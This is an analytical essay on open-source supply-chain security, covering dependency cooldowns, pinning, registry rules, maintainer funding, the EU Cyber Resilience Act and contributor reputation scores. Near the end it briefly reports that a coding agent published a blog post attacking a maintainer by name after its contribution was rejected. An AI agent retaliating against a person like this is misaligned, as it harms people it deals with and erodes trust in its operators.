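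The simulation suggests that help might do the most good if it went to a small number of core projects, because many others could benefit. Tsakpinis and colleagues found much the same for maintenance on PyPI. The 5% figure measures software quality, not how much a malicious release of a core project would cost or how much its users should pay to prevent one.

### Evidence from real decisions

The evidence for the models' predictions about security spending is much weaker than the mathematics behind them. Simon and Omar illustrate their results with a numerical example, and Huang and colleagues use no new data. Chan and colleagues used a real map of the internet but invented the costs, so their experiment shows what the model predicts on a realistic network, not what network owners spend.

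Boysel's work is most closely connected to real behaviour, because it uses maintainers' actual decisions. But those decisions concern programming work and dependencies, not security budgets. They don't show whether one firm's protection leads its partners to buy more, as in the tipping example, or to free ride. They also don't show whether protection diverts attackers.

A direct test would need spending figures from connected firms, and a change in one firm's protection that the others didn't cause. A large customer might create such a change by suddenly requiring some of its suppliers to improve their security. If the other suppliers then spent more, that would support tipping, while a fall in their spending would suggest free riding. Researchers would still have to separate both effects from a general rise in fear of attacks, which could make every firm spend more at once.

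## Should users install new releases at once or wait?

A single user of a popular package can't deter attackers, but can avoid many malicious releases by waiting a few days while other people look for malicious code. Waiting can also delay the fix for a flaw that attackers already exploit. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

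### The best delay

Suppose a new release is malicious with probability m, and the chance that the malicious code is still undetected after t days is e^(−t/T), where T is the average detection time. The release fixes a serious flaw with probability f, and on each day without the fix, attackers exploit that flaw with probability r. If either kind of attack costs the user L, waiting t days gives an expected loss of about

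L × (m × e^(−t/T) + f × r × t).

Each extra day removes less of the risk from malicious code than the day before, but adds the same amount to the risk from the old flaw. The user should stop waiting when the two amounts are equal, so that (m/T) × e^(−t/T) = f × r. Solving for t gives

t = T × ln(m / (f × r × T)).

For illustration, suppose 1 release in 10,000 is malicious and 1 in 50 fixes a serious flaw. Malicious releases take half a day to detect on average, and a user without the fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of being attacked through the flaw. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 100, and the best delay is about 2.3 days. If an attack costs the user $1 million, installing at once has an expected loss of $100 per release. Waiting 2.3 days lowers it to about $5.60, of which $4.60 comes from delaying fixes.

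The best delay isn't very sensitive to m. It would rise only to about 3.5 days if malicious releases were ten times as common. This helps because nobody has a good estimate of m for updates to established packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, but many probably concern new look-alike packages, which nobody would receive as an update.

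A few attacks stay hidden much longer than the rest, so a single exponential curve is also too simple. Suppose one malicious release in ten takes 100 days to detect on average. Waiting another day would cut the expected loss from these slow cases by about 10 cents but cost $2 in missed fixes. The best delay would still be about 2.3 days, and nearly $10 of expected loss would remain. Users need other defences against attacks like the one on XZ Utils, whose backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days.

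### Who finds the malicious code?

William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks. According to the blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026), attackers in eight of them had less than a week before someone stopped them. He concluded that waiting seven days before installing a release would have prevented most of the attacks from reaching users, and that a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that we can't infer this from past attacks, because people detected them when many users installed new releases immediately, and detection may take longer if everyone waits.

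The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects to cooldowns on moral grounds. It argues that they work because people who don't use them install the malicious release, suffer the attack and raise the alarm, so those who wait rely on other people's misfortune.

Suppose detection does depend on early users, and the average detection time rises from half a day to two days because many users now wait. If the other numbers stay the same, the best delay rises to about 6.4 days. The table shows the expected loss per release for several delays.

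| Delay | Detection takes half a day on average | Detection takes two days on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 1 day | $16 | $63 |
| 3 days | $6 | $28 |
| 7 days | $14 | $17 |
| 14 days | $28 | $28 |

Waiting seven days is safer than waiting three if the detection time is uncertain. It costs $8 more when detection is fast but saves $11 when it is slow. However, if everyone responds to slower detection by waiting longer, even fewer people install releases early. If only users can detect an attack and all of them wait seven days, the attack just starts a week later.

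The usual reply is that malware can be detected without anyone being harmed. In a forum thread about the essay, posted by carlana, a commenter who claimed to have written the original argument for cooldowns accepted that they are a form of free riding. But the commenter said users rely on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly, rather than on other maintainers. These companies can download a release and examine it on an isolated machine. One good scanner can then protect everybody, as in the best-effort case. The commenter cited the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks as examples that scanning companies had detected.

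A few cases suggest that scanners find crude malware quickly but that users still matter for detection when the code is well hidden. Callum McMahon, who traced the March attack on LiteLLM, was one of its victims, and Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, was using an infected version. But Aikido detected the attack on chalk and debug within five minutes, and an outside researcher spotted the one on TanStack. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of who detected recent attacks.

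Maintainers can detect some attacks too. A commenter in the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* points out that a delay gives them time to notice a release they didn't make, even if nobody has installed it.

The free-riding essay proposes that registries hold every new release in an "upload queue" for a few days before anyone can install it normally. Scanners, maintainers and volunteer testers would examine it during that time. This would be fairer, because nobody would become an early user by accident. But it would work only if those people could find malicious code before it harmed ordinary users, and if they can, cooldowns don't depend on such harm either. The forum thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, posted by quad, discusses releasing each new version to a growing share of users, which would still expose some people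 to the early risk.

Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns. Datadog, which sells security tools, warns that attackers may delay their malware until the waiting period has passed. The worm of February 2026 already waited two to four days before searching a machine more thoroughly. A longer cooldown helps against this only if someone can recognise the code before it acts. But a long delay also gives scanners and the real maintainer more time to find the release before the attacker gains anything from it.

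### Who uses cooldowns?

Dependabot, a GitHub tool that opens pull requests to update a project's dependencies, has offered a cooldown since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most popular repositories that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of these, or about 9%, had adopted a cooldown. The largest monthly increases came in March and April, around the time of the axios attack, but the study could not establish whether the attack had caused them.

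The researchers read the messages and discussions that accompanied each adoption. They could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was part of it in 83. In 43 of those 83, a developer was responding to a warning from a tool, such as zizmor, that checks configuration files for security problems.

The adopters could set a separate delay for each system that supplies their dependencies, such as npm or GitHub Actions. Of the 244 general delays they had set, 157 (64%) were seven days. Projects that later changed their general delay always raised it from three or four days to seven. That doesn't make seven days the best choice, since many developers may have chosen it to clear a warning from zizmor, which by default flags any shorter cooldown.

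None of the 135 projects had abandoned cooldowns by the end of the study. Three turned them off while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, then restored them. This suggests that projects find cooldowns easy to keep using, but the study measured adoption, not effectiveness. It did not compare the projects' delays with the timing of any attacks, and Tanaka and colleagues say they have no evidence that cooldowns prevent incidents. Adopters also had about twice as many contributors as other projects (a median of 360 against 179), so even if they had a lower rate of incidents, cooldowns might not be the cause.

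In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for all Dependabot users (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). This will probably increase adoption more than a year of voluntary use did. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. But widely reported attacks tend to involve popular packages, and attacks on less popular ones may take longer to detect.

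Dependabot's cooldown delays only the pull requests that Dependabot opens. A programmer who updates a package by hand can still get a version released ten minutes ago, unless the package manager has its own cooldown. pnpm added one in September 2025, npm followed in February 2026, and the main Python installers now have one too. *package managers need to cool down* counted at least fourteen names for the setting and found that the standard tools for Go and PHP still lacked it. A cooldown set in one project's files may not protect a programmer who installs a package outside that project.

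### Why pinning can backfire

Some projects go further than a cooldown and pin their dependencies, accepting one exact version of each package instead of a range. A pinned package can't change until someone edits the version number. But a project can pin only its direct dependencies this way, and those may still accept any new version of their own dependencies.

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated the effect of pinning direct dependencies in 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects that use npm. They reconstructed each project's dependencies at five dates over a year, using an npm option that ignores releases after a chosen date. They did this once with the project's real version ranges and once with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. Then they counted the "floating" links, through which a new release could arrive automatically.

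Pinning lowered the average number of floating links only from 432 to 428. It helped small projects, but less so as the number of dependencies grew, and above about 498 dependencies it increased the number of floating links. About 26% of the projects that were not npm packages were larger than that. By the study's fitted formula, pinning removes about 17% of the floating links in a project with 50 dependencies and adds about 13% in one with 2,000.

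The reason is that npm tries to install one copy of a package that works for everything that needs it. Suppose the weather app accepts any 1.x version of its date package from 1.4.0 up, and its map package needs version 1.4.2 or later of the same date package. npm can install the newest 1.x version for both. If the programmers pin the date package at 1.4.0, npm has to install a second, newer copy for the map package. If version 1.4.0 also depends on a time-zone package that later versions no longer use, and accepts any new release of it, the pin adds another supplier that an attacker could compromise.

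The study may overstate this harm. It counts links rather than packages, and a second link to a package that could already infect the project adds little danger. Pinning to the lowest allowed version also probably creates more conflicts than pinning to the version already in use. But even without the reversal, the average benefit is tiny. Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known flaws from 2.1 to 2.7 per project, assuming that nobody updated the pins.

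He et al. recommend that applications use a lockfile instead, which also covers transitive dependencies. Only 44% of the projects they checked had stored one with their source code. A cooldown complements a lockfile by keeping very new releases out of planned updates.

The study also simulated what would happen if a few important packages pinned their dependencies on everyone's behalf. Their maintainers review every update, catch all malicious ones and pass on the rest immediately. The attacker picks at random from the 1,000 packages whose compromise would affect the most downloads. With no defence, the average attack affects 1.93% of all npm downloads.

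| Packages that take part | Risk reduction, pinning direct dependencies | Risk reduction, pinning all dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

Pinning all dependencies works better because it also protects users from malicious releases of indirect dependencies. But maintainers would need to publish lockfiles that apply to their users, and npm 12 ignores such lockfiles. The assumption of perfect, instant review is also very optimistic. Still, having a small group inspect new releases on purpose, ideally with funding from the companies that benefit, would answer part of the free-riding objection.

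### Exceptions for urgent fixes

A cooldown that also delayed urgent fixes would be dangerous. The blog post *patch fast let it bake* notes that CISA has set a two-week deadline for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and is moving towards shorter deadlines for the most urgent cases. A seven-day cooldown would use up half of that two-week period.

In this model, users should install urgent fixes sooner than ordinary releases. If a user knows that a release fixes a serious flaw, f rises from 1 in 50 to 1, and the best delay falls from 2.3 days to about eight hours. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and have a 1% chance per day of reaching this user, the user should install the fix at once. Letting urgent fixes skip the cooldown also makes it less risky to wait longer for other releases. If nine in ten serious fixes skip it, the best delay for everything else rises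 to about 3.5 days.

Tools make different exceptions to the cooldown. Dependabot opens pull requests for security fixes immediately and makes pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, skip their own cooldowns for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a known security problem. npm and pnpm let a project list packages that never have to wait, but if an attacker later compromises a listed package, the malicious release skips the cooldown too. The design for Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, avoids this by having the programmer approve a single version, so the next release still has to wait.

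A cooldown can accidentally let new releases through because of how it measures their age. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures a version's age from the date of the underlying code change, not from its publication, so a version whose code is 100 days old can pass a seven-day cooldown the day after its release.

An attacker could also try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. Labeling it a bug fix, as the axios attackers did with their version numbers, doesn't bypass Dependabot's cooldown, because the security updates that skip it depend on a published advisory. But an attacker who controls a maintainer's account could announce a false vulnerability and urge everyone to update, and a worried user might then override the cooldown by hand. In the example of a flaw under active attack, installing at once is still best unless more than 1 in 200 supposed fixes are malicious. Above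 that rate, even a short wait is worthwhile, and it gives someone time to check that the vulnerability is real.

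## Can registries, funders and laws change the incentives?

A maintainer can often prevent an attack cheaply, but users bear most of the cost if it succeeds. Suppose 10,000 firms use a package that has a 2% chance each year of a malicious release, and that such a release would cost each firm $1,000 on average. Together they expect to lose $200,000 a year. The maintainer could halve the risk with $2,000 worth of work, which would save the firms $100,000. But if an attack would cost the maintainer only $5,000 in clean-up, the work would save the maintainer $50. Each firm would save $10, too little to justify contacting the maintainer.

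Legal scholars use the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A registry can require that party to act, and a funder can pay for the work. A law can also shift some of the loss to a company that can afford to prevent it.

### Registry rules and defaults

A registry's rules apply to everyone who publishes or installs there, and its defaults affect people who would never change a setting. Few popular projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown before GitHub made it the default.

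For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2024) surveyed 80 maintainers who had experience of a published vulnerability in their own project, and interviewed 22 of them. Asked what kept them from using GitHub's security features, 33 mentioned a lack of awareness, 26 found the features too complex and 23 thought them unnecessary. Respondents wrote their own lists of reasons, so some who left out a reason may still have shared it. A good default removes the first two obstacles, because maintainers don't have to discover the feature or set it up.

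Security features that are on by default can still take up maintainers' time. A platform can turn on a scanner for everyone with little effort, but volunteers then have to sort through the alarms. In the same survey, 25 respondents said they lacked time to deal with vulnerabilities, and 24 complained of false alarms and other noise from security features. Eleven of the 22 interviewees were their project's only maintainer.

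The evidence on mandatory two-factor authentication comes mostly from individual attacks. Kalu and colleagues describe how attackers took over a maintainer's npm account in 2018 and published malicious updates to ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. The account had no two-factor authentication, so a mandate would probably have helped. A mandate would not have stopped the phishing of Josh Junon or protected projects whose stolen tokens were exempt from the second check. Requiring physical security keys would stop more phishing, because a key works only on the website it is registered with, but maintainers would have to buy and look after the keys.

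Applying demanding rules only to the most influential maintainers would limit the burden. If a rule takes five hours a year to follow, 100,000 maintainers would spend 500,000 hours a year on it. The 391 npm maintainers who could each reach more than 10,000 packages in 2018 would spend fewer than 2,000. But attackers can use maintainer accounts that fall just below the cut-off. For example, control of event-stream alone would not have put its new maintainer above that cut-off.

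Volunteers can fairly object that they never agreed to work for the registry. If strict rules drive them away, they leave abandoned packages that attackers can take over. Registries can partly address this by choosing rules that require no work from most people. PyPI's 14-day limit on adding files, for example, affected very few projects.

### Paying maintainers

Of the 80 projects in Ayala and colleagues' survey, 49 had no funding. When asked what would help, 32 respondents wanted money specifically for security, such as a pool for paying people who report flaws. Slightly more wanted practical support, with 39 asking for help sorting and analysing vulnerability reports and 37 asking for help setting up security features.

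Some programmes already pay for this kind of work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds widely used open-source projects with public money. Microsoft and Google started the Alpha-Omega project in 2022 with $5 million, and it has paid for a security engineer at the Python Software Foundation. The foundation runs PyPI, so a grant like that can help thousands of projects.

The XZ Utils attack is the best argument for paying maintainers. Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, might have resisted the pressure to share control if he had received a salary or worked with a paid colleague.

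Funding alone doesn't ensure that code gets reviewed. SolarWinds, Grafana Labs and LiteLLM all had paid staff when attackers got in. A maintainer who works alone has nobody to check their changes, even if they are paid. Two respondents in the survey said they ignored vulnerability reports. One said financial support would help most, but the other thought security policies were unnecessary unless a project was extremely sensitive, so a grant might not change that person's behaviour.

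Funders could pay for review. In He and colleagues' simulation, the risk to users fell by 51% when the maintainers of 20 important npm packages reviewed updates and fully pinned their dependencies, and by 76% when the maintainers of 100 packages did so. If each package needed one full-time reviewer at $150,000 a year, the first 20 would cost $3 million a year and the other 80 would cost $12 million. The first $3 million would reduce risk about twice as much as the next $12 million. Real reviewers would reduce it less, because they would miss some malicious updates.

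The effect of funding is hard to measure. The survey can't show whether funded projects are safer, because its participants all came from projects with a known vulnerability. Funders also tend to choose important projects, which attract more attacks. A programme with more suitable applicants than it can fund could choose among them by lottery, then compare how quickly the winners and losers fix flaws. Malicious releases are probably too rare for a small programme to measure directly.

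### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers, the companies that sell software or connected devices under their own name. It also applies to sellers outside the EU and does not exempt small firms, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The weather app's developers count as a manufacturer if they sell it in Europe, but the volunteers who maintain its date-formatting package do not, provided they don't make money from it.

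The Act also creates a category of "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable.

| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, check components, fix flaws | 11 December 2027 |
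| Open-source steward | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report some flaws and incidents | 11 December 2027 |
| Volunteer who earns nothing from the software | None | – |

From December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities in every component of a product, including free packages from volunteers. They must do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a package must tell the package's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

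The EU Cyber Resilience Act's rules on choosing components are less likely to stop a malicious release. Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence", and the EU suggests checking whether a package gets regular security updates, looking for known vulnerabilities or running extra tests. Early in 2024, XZ Utils had an active maintainer and no public record of the backdoor, so only the extra tests might have found it.

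If 500 manufacturers each spend $2,000 checking the same package, they spend $1 million on largely the same work. A shared $50,000 audit would cost them $100 each and could be much more thorough. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software, which manufacturers, users or governments could pay for. Manufacturers could then use their compliance budgets to fund shared reviews.

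The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before it began. Once a manufacturer is reasonably certain that something reportable has happened, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives a hijacked security-update channel as an example of a severe incident.

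Even a prompt report would often come too late to stop the first misuse of stolen credentials, which can happen within hours. But an early warning could help in a slower case like Grafana's, where the intruder waited 60 hours. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, though the Act sets no deadline in hours for this.

Companies file reports through a single online platform, which opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The platform has no automated filing yet, so companies must type each report into a form. Voluntary reporting, which volunteers outside the Act could use, will come in a later phase.

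Some companies worry that helping a project could make them its steward under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance did not clarify that incidental supporters are exempt. If companies stopped helping as a result, the Act would harm the projects it relies on. The legal text gives them some reassurance, since a steward must provide sustained support and play a main role, and funding from manufacturers does not by itself make a project commercial.

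The manufacturer's duties under the Act largely do not apply to registries, because merely hosting a package does not count as putting it on the market. This protects non-profit registries from obligations they couldn't afford, but it also means the Act puts little pressure on the organisations whose rules could protect the most users.

A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products, which can include damage caused by a lack of security updates, even if they were not at fault. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that isn't on any checklist. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company that loses its cloud credentials in an attack would have to rely on a contract or another law.

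### The United States drops its standard form

The US government tried to use its buying power instead. A 2022 policy required its software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) cancelled that requirement on 23 January 2026. Russell Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which sets such rules for federal agencies. Agencies can still use the old declaration form or ask for a bill of materials in their contracts, and they must keep a complete inventory of their software. The administration had already withdrawn an order to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

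Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of 12 people from six US agencies, gives this view some support. Participants compared a secure development process to a clean kitchen, which can still produce dangerous food. SolarWinds' managers could have signed a form attesting to such a process in good faith while intruders were altering Orion on the build server.

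The same meeting also shows why agencies might want a common rule. Even before the change, some suppliers refused to provide full bills of materials because the government didn't directly require them. One participant said their agency's size helped it insist, but smaller agencies don't have that advantage. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the new approach to create more uncertainty for suppliers too, because agencies can now make different demands.

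Dropping the form probably removes little direct protection against supply-chain attacks, but it weakens the agencies' bargaining position. European law may restore some of that leverage, because suppliers that sell the same products in the EU will have to prepare bills of materials from December 2027. They will then find it harder to tell a US agency that they can't prepare one.

### Reputation scores for contributors

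None of these rules tells a maintainer whether to trust a stranger who offers help. Kalu and colleagues propose ARMS, a system that would score contributors on their security record. In its simplest form, the score is

R = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇,

where each S is a measure between 0 and 1, and each α is the weight given to it. Two of the measures cover the contributor's own work, such as how serious their security flaws were and how quickly they fixed them. The other five cover security settings in projects the contributor controls. The system would then adjust the score for how long the person has been active and how well connected they are. Maintainers would get advice, such as asking for a second reviewer, and would still make the decision themselves.

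Kalu and colleagues argue that Jia Tan would have scored poorly when joining XZ Utils in October 2021, because the account was only nine months old and had little public history. But the backdoor appeared more than two years later. If the system multiplied the score R by the account's age in years divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, the multiplier would have risen from 0.25 when Jia Tan joined to more than 0.9 when the backdoor appeared.

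| Contributor | R before adjustment | Age factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan, October 2021 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Honest newcomer with a nine-month-old account | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Jia Tan, February 2024 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

The values of R are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The score can't distinguish Jia Tan from an honest newcomer at the start, and it is high when the attack comes. Kalu and colleagues accept that such a system is ineffective against someone who deliberately builds trust over time, but they point out that doing so takes a lot of resources. That may deter criminals who want quick money, but a state can wait, and AI could reduce the resources needed.

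To avoid shutting out newcomers, ARMS would treat missing information as unknown and recommend smaller changes or closer review instead of rejection. Closer review takes time that many maintainers don't have, so some may ignore low-scoring strangers. Contributors would have to agree to share their scores, so an attacker with a bad record could refuse and look like a beginner. Kalu and colleagues expect that scoring will discourage some people from contributing, and suggest limiting it to critical projects such as the Linux kernel.

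An operator can also abandon a coding agent with a bad record and return with another under a new name. In February 2026, after a maintainer rejected an agent's poor contribution, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. A score would be useful in such a case only if it applied to the operator as well as the agent.

Maintainers already judge contributors by reputation and tend to favour people they know. A consistent reputation score could be fairer, and might reveal a careless contributor whom a busy maintainer would miss. But Kalu and colleagues have not yet run their planned tests of whether the score predicts security problems. They also exclude stolen accounts, which attackers used in many of the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

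Requiring a second person to approve every release, whatever the author's score, would have made Jia Tan's attack harder. Maintainers who work alone would first need to find a reviewer, and someone might have to pay that reviewer.
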